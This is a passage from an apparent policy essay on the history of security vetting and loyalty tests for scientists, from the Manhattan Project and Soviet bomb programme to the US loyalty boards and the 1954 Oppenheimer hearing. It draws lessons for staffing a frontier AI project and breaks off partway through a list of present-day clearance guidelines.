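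A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If the piece of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is called the critical mass. Physicists had generally assumed that this would be tons. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that it was about one kilogram for pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that the explosion would equal that of about 1,000 tons of dynamite.

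They gave the six-page paper to Mark Oliphant, their head of department, who sent it to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser on air defence. The paper reached a government committee, later called MAUD, which concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The official history by Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the paper and the German air raids with giving the British work an urgency that the Americans did not yet share.

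The officials who received the Frisch-Peierls memorandum at first excluded the two men who wrote it. According to the University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls*, the authorities classified the memorandum and did not let either man see it again. They also didn't tell the two men what was happening at first, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*, but later invited them onto a MAUD subcommittee.

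The usual story that a ban on aliens in radar produced the bomb is roughly right, but it simplifies how the ban worked. Peierls was no longer an alien when he wrote the memorandum. *1940–45*, a chapter of his published letters, dates his naturalisation to February 1940 and adds that the limits on his research continued through the first year of the war. Officials evidently still distrusted him because of his origins. The ban also didn't keep refugees out of radar work entirely. Oliphant, whose laboratory was working on radar, gave Peierls theoretical problems without saying what they were for, and Peierls guessed. By the summer of 1941 the radar research team in Manchester included Oscar Buneman, a German refugee, as his wife recalled in *Aliens and Atoms*.

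Exclusion can still do harm, because not every talented person who is shut out finds other useful work. Frisch and Peierls happened to be experts in a neglected subject that turned out to matter more than the one they were barred from, and their head of department knew whom to approach. A refugee chemist with neither advantage would have been lost to the war effort.

Kassimeris and Price (2023) report that Britain gave wartime clearance to a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime. Their paper, *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, uses files from MI5, Britain's Security Service, to study atomic scientists after the war.

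### The Manhattan Project: who got a waiver

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American bomb project, made the same choice openly. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes routine clearance for everyone and a more thorough check for anyone with a doubtful background or thin records, typically scientists who had recently arrived from Europe. Because trained people were scarce, project leaders weighed the risk of employing each doubtful person against what he could contribute. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," Groves recalled. He accepted more risk to the secret in order to go faster, which is the reverse of Aschenbrenner's trade.

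According to the project's declassified history, as reported in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, agents handled more than 1,000 general investigations of suspected subversives, more than 1,500 leaks, about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 of espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. The subversion cases amounted to less than one for every hundred employees at the workforce's peak, and the true proportion was lower because turnover brought the total number of employees above that peak. The official accounts describe individual removals but give no total, so readers cannot work out from them how often a distrusted person kept the job.

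J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most important scientist the Manhattan Project cleared despite security officers' doubts. In February 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, chose him to direct Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance at the time. He had given money to communist causes until the previous year, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been party members. In June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the party. In July Groves ordered his clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", calling him absolutely essential.

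Pash, a security officer, offered three options for handling Oppenheimer and recommended keeping him, warning him that the government knew about his past, and assigning him bodyguards who would also watch him. He reasoned that Oppenheimer's ambition would make him cooperate. People often leave this out and say that General Groves overruled security men who wanted Oppenheimer out. A few weeks later, Oppenheimer told Pash about a possible leak at Berkeley but refused to name the friend involved until Groves ordered him to. Groves still kept him on.

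Oppenheimer could not get the same treatment for others. In 1943 he asked for David Bohm, one of his students, to come to Los Alamos. The army refused because of Bohm's politics, though it cited his relatives in Europe as the reason. It then classified Bohm's research, so he could not write up his thesis. Another young Berkeley physicist, Rossi Lomanitz, received his draft papers just as he was about to be promoted. Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, protested, but the army drafted him anyway.

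The Manhattan Project's standard practice was to remove scientists it distrusted. The Berkeley laboratory dismissed employees whom investigators believed were passing information to the Soviet Union, and the army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. The Chicago laboratory also dismissed several suspects in 1944. The army had already called up one of them and sent him to northern Canada, where officials found highly classified papers in his luggage and moved him to the Pacific. The suspicion of him was plainly justified. But the project treated suspicion as enough to act against the Berkeley physicists David Bohm and Rossi Lomanitz, whom no court convicted of spying.

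Even famous scientists could be denied a security waiver. In 1940 army intelligence advised against letting Albert Einstein do secret work, and he never joined the Manhattan Project. Officials later consulted him on a narrow problem without explaining its purpose. The project probably lost little by excluding him, since he was not a nuclear physicist.

### Szilard and Rotblat

Leo Szilard would have been a much larger loss. The Hungarian physicist thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, helped prompt Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, and was among the refugees who urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission in 1939, before the government asked. He was also argumentative. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that would have interned Szilard as an enemy alien until the end of the war. Stimson refused to sign it. Arthur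 Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, objected to losing Szilard.

Szilard stayed on the project under surveillance. In June 1943, after agents had followed him for months and found nothing, Groves told them to continue because one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information. By that reasoning, no surveillance result could have cleared Szilard. His case also shows that waivers did not always come from Groves. A civilian above Groves and a scientist below him kept Szilard on the project even though Groves wanted him removed.

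Szilard complained about compartmentalization rather than his own clearance. He told Congress after the war that the project could have had a bomb eighteen months earlier if people on different parts of it had been able to compare notes. Nobody can test that figure, and he had spent three years fighting Groves. But Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month because of the same policy. Franck, who had moved to Chicago, conceded that strict secrecy had been necessary but still thought it had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Groves believed the policy made people concentrate on their jobs.

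Joseph Rotblat is the best-known scientist to have left the project for reasons of conscience. He was a Polish physicist on the British team, and Groves waived the rule that its members must be British subjects because Rotblat did not want to become one. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb, and he asked to go home. According to his account, published some forty years later, security officers then produced a file accusing him of planning to fly to Soviet-held Poland and hand over secrets. He said he showed that most of it was invented, but had to promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He told them he was worried about his family in Poland.

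Much of that story rests on Rotblat's word. If his account is accurate, vetting was relaxed to let him in and did not remove him, but security officers kept his objection from reaching people who might have shared it. A study of dissent that counted only dismissals would miss this.

### What vetting missed: Fuchs and Hall

None of the spies who did the most damage at Los Alamos lost a clearance during the war. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* records that Fuchs, a German physicist, had been an active communist before he fled to Britain in 1933. The German consul in Bristol told the local police about this in 1934, but British officials tended to discount the information because it came from Nazi Germany's police.

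Britain interned Fuchs in 1940 and shipped him to Canada. The Royal Society, the national academy of science, listed him among the scientists it wanted released urgently. Officials made an "exceptional case" for him that October, according to an MI5 memorandum quoted in *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* on Coldspur, a blog by an independent researcher whose wider conclusions are disputed. Peierls recruited him for the British bomb project in 1941. Kassimeris and Price found that MI5 had concerns about Fuchs and that Peierls vouched for him.

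Officials raised questions about Fuchs at least four times. Each time they mainly checked whether he was politically active in Britain, and they cleared him because he was not. They were looking for open agitation, which a spy would avoid and which Fuchs had given up anyway. He offered his services to the Russians after joining the project, so even a perfect check when he joined would have found a communist past but no espionage.

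When Fuchs went to America with the British team in 1943, Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its people had been cleared, so the Americans treated Britain's exception for Fuchs as an ordinary clearance. In 1947, after the security officer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, became suspicious, MI5 watched Fuchs for several months but saw nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers. *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British government's historians, explains that intercepted Soviet signals traffic finally exposed him.

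Theodore Hall had even less of a past to examine, since he was 18 when Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard. He approached Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York late in 1944. Decrypted Soviet messages identified him years later, but prosecutors never charged him. The laboratory also admitted David Greenglass, an army machinist who had belonged to a communist youth group.

Fuchs's case supports strict vetting. A rule against anyone with a communist past would have kept him out, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The same rule would also have excluded Oppenheimer and many left-wing British scientists whom nobody has ever shown to be spies, and it would probably have let Hall through. Whether it would have been worthwhile depends on how much longer the project would have taken without the people it excluded, which nobody knows.

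The Manhattan Project's security staff did not know how badly they were doing. In *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) describes a page from the project's internal history, written in 1944, in which officials concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. They had caught people at Berkeley and Chicago and took this as evidence that the system worked.

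### The Soviet Union: physicists whom the state needed

Stalin's police imprisoned or shot some physicists in the purges of the 1930s, and the government stopped others from leaving. Pyotr Kapitsa, who had made his career at Cambridge, went home for a holiday in 1934 and the authorities revoked his passport, as *Love and Physics* (2019) recounts. The police arrested the theorist Lev Landau in 1938 and released him a year later after Kapitsa vouched for him. Kapitsa argued that he needed Landau to explain a discovery about liquid helium. There was no Soviet bomb project in 1939, although writers sometimes say that the bomb saved Landau.

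Stalin made the bomb a priority in August 1945 and put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge. Yuli Khariton became scientific head of the weapons laboratory, although he had studied at Cambridge, his mother had emigrated and the secret police had arrested his father in 1940. Ties like those could be fatal in Stalin's Russia and would be serious problems under guideline B today.

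Managers could also get protection for scientists below the very top. Lev Altshuler, an expert on how explosions compress metal, told a visiting commission in the early 1950s that he disagreed with the party's line on genetics, and the commission wanted him removed. According to later recollections by people at the laboratory, Khariton telephoned Beria, who asked only whether Khariton really needed him. Khariton said yes, and Altshuler stayed.

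Party ideologues and some physicists planned a conference for March 1949 to denounce "idealist" ideas in relativity and quantum theory, but the authorities called it off. A similar campaign had wrecked Soviet genetics the year before. The story of the cancellation is famous, and in its usual version Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, told Beria that without those theories there would be no bomb. Stalin then said that they could leave the physicists in peace and always shoot them later.

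Both remarks come from recollections that emerged long afterwards. The bomb plausibly explains the cancellation, and the contrast with genetics supports this, but the physicists were also divided among themselves and had other powerful friends. In another story, which is probably apocryphal, Beria allotted medals after the first test according to who would have been shot if it had failed.

The Soviet project treated scientists who refused to cooperate differently from those with suspicious backgrounds. Kapitsa quarrelled with Beria and left the project at the end of 1945. Nobody arrested him, but he lost his institute in 1946 and regained it only after Stalin's death. Landau did calculations for the bomb while the secret police watched him, and the government never again let him travel to the West, even when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to help.

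### Who could waive, and how long it lasted

| Scientist | Role | Who intervened | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg | Theorist, German uranium research | Himmler | Kept his position until Germany's defeat |
| Peierls | Theorist, British project | Scientific advisers | Lost his clearance in 1957 |
| Oppenheimer | Director of Los Alamos | Groves | Lost his clearance in 1954 |
| Szilard | Physicist at Chicago | Stimson and Compton | Stayed until the war ended |
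| Lomanitz | Junior physicist at Berkeley | Lawrence and Oppenheimer, without success | Drafted in 1943 |
| Altshuler | Explosives physicist | Khariton and Beria | Stayed for many years |

Most of the successful waivers came from people who would answer for the project's result. Groves told the Secretary of War in 1947 that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared Oppenheimer. Groves could clear him because he was in charge of both security and building the bomb, and so had to weigh one against the other. Beria was in the same position. A security officer is blamed for admitting a spy but not for losing a discovery that a rejected scientist would have made. A modern project should therefore expect fewer waivers if its adjudicators decide them than if its director does.

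In Britain and the United States, the protection weakened after the war. In November 1946 an MI5 officer wrote that, whatever a refugee's value to atomic research, his "possible danger to security" would be a prime issue, which is nearly the opposite of Groves's rule. At the 1954 hearing, Groves said he would not clear Oppenheimer under the standards then in force. MI5 kept a file on Peierls until 1953 and found no evidence of wrongdoing in fifteen years. Harwell still withdrew his clearance in 1957 at the Americans' request, as Sabine Lee recounts in a chapter of *Love and Physics*. Peierls resigned as a Harwell consultant.

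A researcher offered a security waiver today might reasonably ask what would happen when the emergency ended. Their work and everything investigators had collected about them would be on record, and the person who backed the waiver might have retired.

People like Oppenheimer may be a poor guide to how the projects treated distrusted scientists in general. Historians write about them because they were important, partly as a result of being allowed to stay, and rarely write about technicians whom the army quietly moved to other posts. Bohm and Lomanitz are better guides to what happened to junior staff, and both lost even though two of the most influential physicists in the country supported them. In May 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections, while Fuchs was running its theoretical physics department.

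The objection does not refute the British evidence, because Kassimeris and Price describe a general relaxation of vetting that applied to many scientists who never became famous. Such a relaxation doesn't require a patron, but it does require a shortage so severe that officials stop enforcing the ordinary rule. It is also easier to arrange when the main enemy is not the country the suspects sympathise with, as in Britain after the Soviet Union became its ally in 1941. Officials at a frontier AI project who were worried about China would be making exceptions for people with ties to China itself.

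Personal waivers would therefore help an AI project much more with rare skills than with staff numbers. In the earlier example of a project that needs experts in five specialities, a director could cover them all by waiving the rules for one willing person in each. But if the project had lost 280 of its 1,000 researchers, those five would make up less than 2 per cent of the loss. If the five were foreign nationals, the President might have to change the rules before a director could grant the waivers.

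## Whom American loyalty tests removed, 1947 to 1954

Groves was responsible for both building the bomb and keeping it secret, so he could keep a scientist whom security officers distrusted. After the war, boards that were not responsible for building a weapon made these decisions. From 1947 the US government tested the loyalty of all its civilian employees, and anyone who wanted access to nuclear secrets had to pass a separate check. This is the best-documented case of a government screening scientists for their politics.

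### From disloyalty to security risk

President Harry Truman created the federal loyalty programme on 21 March 1947, a few months after Republicans had won Congress partly by accusing his administration of harbouring communists. *Executive Order 9835*, as published by the Truman Library, required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering a civilian job in the executive branch, and the FBI checked the names of people already there. The grounds for removal included spying, sabotage, advocating violent revolution, and membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any group the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Investigators could keep their informants' names secret even from the department judging the case.

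According to Storrs's *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* (2015), the Attorney General's list grew to about 280 organisations, very few of which did anything illegal. Agencies circulated the list to their staff. The copy in the Veterans Administration's *Employee Loyalty Program* begins with Japanese groups such as the Black Dragon Society.

The order did not say how sure officials had to be. In *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, Handler (2026) used the archives of the Loyalty Review Board, which heard appeals, to reconstruct how the board chose a standard. Its chairman, Seth Richardson, first thought that employees had to prove their loyalty beyond a reasonable doubt. A colleague pointed out that the order's drafters had meant to make dismissal harder than it had been during the war, and the board decided that the evidence of disloyalty had to outweigh the evidence against it. The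 board also ruled that only present disloyalty counted, and that membership of a listed group did not prove it.

Congress thought this let too many people off. Richardson's successor, Hiram Bingham, persuaded Truman to change the standard in 1951, and President Dwight Eisenhower replaced it in 1953.

| Year | Rule | Officials could remove someone if |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Executive Order 9835 | there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal |
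| 1950 | Public Law 733, for eleven sensitive agencies | the head of the agency thought national security required it |
| 1951 | Executive Order 10241 | there was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty |
| 1953 | Executive Order 10450 | keeping the person was not clearly consistent with national security |

If a board had thought there was a one in five chance that a chemist was disloyal, he would have kept his job in 1947, because the evidence was mostly in his favour. *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) changed the test to reasonable doubt about loyalty, and he would have lost his job, since a 20 per cent chance is surely a reasonable doubt. By 1953 he could lose it even if the board was certain of his loyalty. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required every employee to be reliable, trustworthy and "of good conduct and character" as well as loyal. Someone who drank too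 much, or whom a foreign power might blackmail, was now a "security risk".

Storrs reports that officials had cleared more than 9,300 people after full investigations under the 1947 standard, and that they reopened at least 2,756 of those cases under the 1951 standard. In 1956 the Supreme Court confined Eisenhower's order to sensitive jobs, but it still covered scientists on secret projects. American clearance rules still contain the phrase "clearly consistent".

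Nuclear scientists also came under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Nobody could see restricted nuclear data until the FBI had reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the bomb programme, had approved them (Wulf, 1976, *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*). This requirement applied to university and company scientists under contract, who were outside the loyalty programme. A scientist on the government payroll could face both procedures, and being cleared in one did not settle the other.

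### How many people left

Accounts of the loyalty programme put the number of dismissals anywhere from about 200 to 2,700. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported an early tally by the Attorney General, in which boards had found 59 employees disloyal and 883 had resigned before a hearing. By the end of April 1951, 308 had been dismissed and 3,103 had resigned, according to *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

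| Account | Period | Removed | Left before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler, from Civil Service Commission reports | 1948–53 | 200 to 300 found disloyal | 2,162 |
| Wulf | 1947–53 | 560 removed or refused a job | 6,828 |
| Storrs | 1947–56 | about 2,700 | about 12,000 |

The figures differ mostly because they cover different people. Handler's lower figures cover employees whose cases reached an agency's loyalty board. Wulf's figures include applicants, and the 6,828 are people who withdrew their applications. Storrs counts employees but not rejected applicants, and continues to 1956, three years after agencies began dismissing people as security risks. Handler also quotes the 2,700 figure, but does not clearly separate it from the smaller number of people whom boards found disloyal.

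The Eisenhower administration added to the confusion by announcing totals for "security risks", which many people took to mean communists. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives one such total, 8,008 people, and reports that 5,912 of the cases did not involve loyalty. The remaining 2,096 and Wulf's 560 add up to 2,656, close to Storrs's 2,700. The match may be a coincidence, since the 8,008 could include resignations.

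All of these numbers are tiny compared with the five million people whom the government screened. But formal removals greatly understate the loss among people who came under suspicion. By Wulf's count, officials referred 26,236 cases to loyalty boards and removed or refused only 2 per cent of them. Counting the people who withdrew, the government lost 28 per cent. Some of them would have taken other jobs anyway, so 28 per cent is an upper limit on the share lost because of the boards. Even so, this is the clearest historical support for the suspicion that denial rates miss most of the people whom vetting turns away.

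The figures do not separate physicists from other employees. Most of the people dismissed held junior jobs, but Storrs found in declassified files that investigations also cut short the careers of many senior officials.

### Former communists, relatives and gay employees

The usual charge was past or present ties to communism. The evidence was often a list of small associations from the 1930s, when the Communist Party had up to 75,000 members and many more people worked alongside them in campaigns against fascism or lynching. Some cases had little to do with the Soviet Union. The Veterans Administration fired James Kutcher, who had lost both legs in the war, because he belonged to a tiny socialist party hostile to Stalin. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* recounts that the Government Printing Office fired Bertha Lomax for belonging to the NAACP, the country's main black civil rights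 organisation.

A person's relatives could put their clearance at risk. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and company executive, lost his clearance in 1953 largely because of left-wing associations that he blamed on his former wife. He could not question the informants against him, and in 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. Wulf notes that the Atomic Energy Commission then became the first agency to let people confront their accusers, with a few exceptions.

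Gay men and lesbians lost their jobs on different grounds. Eisenhower's order listed "sexual perversion" among its criteria, but the State Department and other agencies had begun removing gay staff several years before. Officials argued that a foreign power could blackmail gay employees. A Senate inquiry in 1950 accepted this argument but could not find an American official who had been blackmailed into betraying secrets. The policy made blackmail easier, because exposure now meant dismissal. Most estimates put the number who lost their jobs at several thousand, but nobody has a reliable count because many resigned quietly. One later victim was Frank Kameny, an astronomer with a Harvard doctorate, whom the Army Map Service fired in 1957.

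This purge removed scientists whose private lives had no connection with their views on weapons or their willingness to challenge superiors. The government lost their skills, and the purge did not obviously make its staff more obedient, except perhaps by teaching those who remained to avoid attention.

### Condon, Frank Oppenheimer and Qian

Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos over compartmentalization, passed every loyalty test that was completed. He became director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, and campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy and scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which investigated alleged subversives, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security".

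*Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) shows that the House Un-American Activities Committee had little evidence against Condon. The committee accused him of no improper act, only of knowing foreigners, left-wingers and one alleged spy. It quoted an FBI letter about the alleged spy but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI reported no evidence that Condon's contacts with the man had anything to do with espionage. The Commerce Department had cleared Condon a week before the committee accused him, the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer, and Truman defended him in public.

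In 1951 the committee revived its charges against Condon, and the new standard of proof required the Commerce Department to review him again. He left for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. The Navy cleared him in June 1954 for secret work there, then withdrew the clearance in October after a newspaper reported it. By then four boards had cleared him. He stopped seeking clearance that December, and New York University withdrew its offer of a post amid rumours that the university would lose federal money.

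Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, worked on uranium separation and at Los Alamos during the war. In 1947 he falsely denied a newspaper report that he had been a communist. Two years later he told HUAC under oath that he and his wife had belonged to the party from about 1937 to 1941, but he refused to name other members. The University of Minnesota accepted his resignation at once. No other university would hire him, so he raised cattle in Colorado for most of the 1950s. He later founded the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Nobody produced evidence that he had spied. Employers had a fair reason to distrust him because he had lied, but the job he lost was an ordinary professorship with no access to secrets.

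Qian Xuesen (often spelled Tsien Hsue-shen) was a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, done secret work during the war and applied for American citizenship. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to a communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. He denied it, and the evidence was thin. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but forbade him to leave because of what he knew. It kept him in the Los Angeles area until 1955, when it let him go during negotiations with China over American prisoners.

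In China, Qian became the first head of the missile research academy, and he trained engineers and organised large projects. Historians regard him as the missile programme's most important organiser and scientific adviser, a smaller role than in some popular accounts, which credit him with China's missiles and even its atomic bomb. He did not design the bomb. The Soviet Union supplied sample missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. China would probably have had missiles without Qian, but later.

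It is also unclear whether Qian would have stayed in America if he had kept his clearance. His father was in China, and he had considered going back before 1950. But he gave the loss of his clearance as his reason for leaving. Dan Kimball, the senior Navy official who had tried to keep him, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the country had ever done. The government held Qian for five years because it worried about what he knew, then let him leave.

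### The case against Robert Oppenheimer

From 1947 to 1952 Robert Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main group of scientific advisers. In October 1949 the group advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon potentially hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Supporters of the bomb, including Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner, lobbied against the advice, and Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes how he angered the Air Force again in 1951 by contributing to a report that favoured small battlefield weapons over reliance on very large bombs.

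In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Today in Civil Liberties History dates the withdrawal of his clearance to 23 December. Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, gave the chance to resign quietly to Oppenheimer, who asked for a hearing instead.

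The letter of charges contained 24 items. Nearly all concerned communist friends, relatives and donations. The Army had known about most of these when Groves cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, and so had the commission when it cleared him again in 1947. One item, serious in a different way, concerned Haakon Chevalier, the friend whom Oppenheimer had at first refused to name to Pash. Early in 1943, Chevalier had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer turned the idea down, but he did not report it for months, and when he did, he invented part of the story to protect Chevalier. The last item was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged others from working on it.

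A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The transcript runs to 993 pages (Linder, 2020, *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*). The board spent a week reading the FBI's files before hearing any evidence. The commission's lawyer could use secret documents, but Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and sometimes had to leave the room. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it heard. Under cross-examination, Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to the security officers in 1943 and could not explain why.

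All three members of the board found that he was loyal and had been discreet with secrets. They nevertheless voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. Gray and Thomas Morgan, a businessman, gave four reasons:

- He had shown a serious disregard for the rules of the security system.
- Other people could influence him too easily.
- His conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future advice.
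- He had been less than candid with the board.

Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. He pointed out that the commission had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

The five commissioners made the final decision on 29 June. Four voted to deny Oppenheimer clearance, and one, the physicist Henry Smyth, voted to restore it (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). Strauss and two colleagues relied on Oppenheimer's associations, his lies about Chevalier and other untruths, and what they called "fundamental defects" in his character. They said they were not judging his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but not their reasoning. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) argued that the majority had blurred important distinctions in the evidence. Because Murray equated loyalty with obedience to the security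 rules, he went further than the majority and called Oppenheimer disloyal.

Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to expire the next day. The commissioners could have let it lapse, which would have ended his need for access to secrets without a public judgement. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert said this was impractical because the clearance also let Oppenheimer advise other scientists and see detailed reports from Los Alamos. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed his explanation.

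In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, overturned the decision to strip Oppenheimer of his security clearance. In her order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*, she blamed the commission's leaders for wanting to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy". She also cited a later internal review by a commission lawyer, who concluded that "the system failed". Her department did not hold a new hearing on whether Oppenheimer should have been cleared.

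### Whether the commission punished dissent

The Atomic Energy Commission's charges against Oppenheimer included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and two of the three board members counted it against him. The commissioners dropped that charge, but three of them still ruled against him, relying on facts that were mostly old. Between 1947 and 1954, the government had adopted a harsher standard, and Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies in the argument over the bomb.

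Other advisers also opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but kept the government's trust. The physicist Isidor Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisers, and Eisenhower sent James Conant, the president of Harvard, to represent the United States in Germany. Unlike Oppenheimer, neither man had a communist past or had lied to security officers. Oppenheimer's past alone had not been enough to exclude him in 1943 or 1947, before he opposed the bomb. This comparison covers only three famous men, but it suggests that vetting is most likely to exclude dissenters whose security files already contain something damaging.

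The commission's decision is defensible. Oppenheimer had lied to counterintelligence officers in wartime about an attempt to obtain atomic secrets, and he was still seeing Chevalier in December 1953. If a clearance depends on obeying security rules, fame should not excuse him from them. A junior physicist who had done the same would have been removed years earlier; the Army had drafted Lomanitz on much weaker grounds. Under a rule that resolves doubt against the applicant, a board could deny him clearance without thinking him a spy.

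The unfair hearing and its convenient timing weaken that argument. Groves had known Chevalier's name since 1943, and the commission had tolerated the incident for seven years. Historians working from copies of Soviet intelligence files have found that Moscow wanted to recruit Oppenheimer, but they have found no good evidence that it succeeded. His opponents probably brought the case because of his views on weapons and won it because he had lied.

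### Scientists' willingness to do secret work

Scientists had been warning about the harm from such cases well before 1954. For *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950), the law professor Walter Gellhorn spent two years on research and interviewed scientists, administrators and defence officials. One of his questions, according to the publisher's description, was whether "fear of the smear" was discouraging scientists from public service. According to Ratner's review, *Too Much Security?* (1950), Gellhorn concluded that the restrictions were endangering America's scientific lead as well as scientists' rights. His interviews do not show how many scientists stayed away from public service.

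The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had founded, campaigned for Condon. Six weeks after HUAC attacked him, about 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, were still willing to endorse a dinner in his honour. The federation also set up a committee to follow loyalty cases. The committee did not reject all vetting. Its statement on Eisenhower's order, which Physics Today printed in 1953, described the new programme as an apparent effort to clear up the confusion of the old one.

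According to Wang, scientists who challenged official policy in the early 1950s risked losing passports, university jobs and grants for unclassified research, as well as security clearances. Some of these penalties outlasted the loyalty programme. In 1969 scientists learned that the federal health department had been keeping people off its advisory panels because they had joined civil rights or antiwar protests.

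Storrs reports that the pool of applicants for federal jobs shrank sharply and took a long time to recover. This finding covers the whole civil service, and low pay may have contributed to the decline. The weapons laboratories kept hiring throughout the 1950s, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952 despite what scientists said about morale. The loyalty programme therefore probably made secret work less attractive but not impossible to staff. The change in who was willing to do that work may have mattered more, because people with a record of political activity had the most reason to stay away.

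### The Venona decrypts

Defenders of the loyalty programme gained their best evidence in 1995, when the government began publishing the Venona decrypts. These were Soviet intelligence messages, mostly from the 1940s, that American codebreakers had partly read. Storrs writes that the decrypts and files from Moscow together indicated that more than 300 American communists, including government officials and people on the Manhattan Project, had passed information to the Soviet Union. Alger Hiss, a former State Department official whom many liberals had defended for decades, was almost certainly one of them. A ban on communists would have kept many of these people out of government.

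The same figures show how imprecise such a ban would have been. If there were 300 informants and 75,000 party members at the peak, about one member in 250 was passing information. The proportion would be lower if it included everyone who had ever joined, and higher among members with secret government work, whom Soviet officers had more reason to recruit. Membership was a good reason to investigate someone with access to secrets but a poor reason to sack a printing clerk, and having been friends with a member ten years earlier was an even weaker reason.

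The codebreakers kept the decrypts secret, so the loyalty boards could not use them to tell these people apart. The boards had to work from informants' stories and lists of organisations, and they made mistakes both in clearing people and in removing them. The Loyalty Review Board cleared William Remington, a government economist whom a former Soviet courier had accused of giving her secrets, and he later went to prison for perjury. It also overruled the State Department and forced out the diplomat John Stewart Service, whom the Supreme Court reinstated in 1957.

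The government also tightened the test after the danger had passed its peak. Most of the spying exposed by the Venona decrypts took place during the Second World War, and Soviet officers shut down many of their American networks after defections in 1945. *A Culture of Secrecy*, written for a government commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, judged that the Communist Party was "completely neutralized" by about 1950. Truman lowered the standard of proof in 1951. Few officials knew what the decrypts contained, and the rest had good reason to think the threat was growing, since Fuchs had recently been exposed and there was a war in Korea.

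## Whether present-day vetting removes dissenters

Under today's clearance rules, opposing a war, campaigning against the President or calling for a halt to AI research is not a listed ground for refusing an applicant who stays within the law. Dissenters can still lose their access in other ways, and the Trump administration openly used several of them in 2025 and 2026. Yet the best-known American leakers of the past sixty years had all passed their vetting.

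### What the allegiance guideline covers

Guideline A of SEAD 4 lists three kinds of conduct that may count against someone:

- taking part in, supporting, training for or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States
- associating or sympathising with people who commit or attempt those acts
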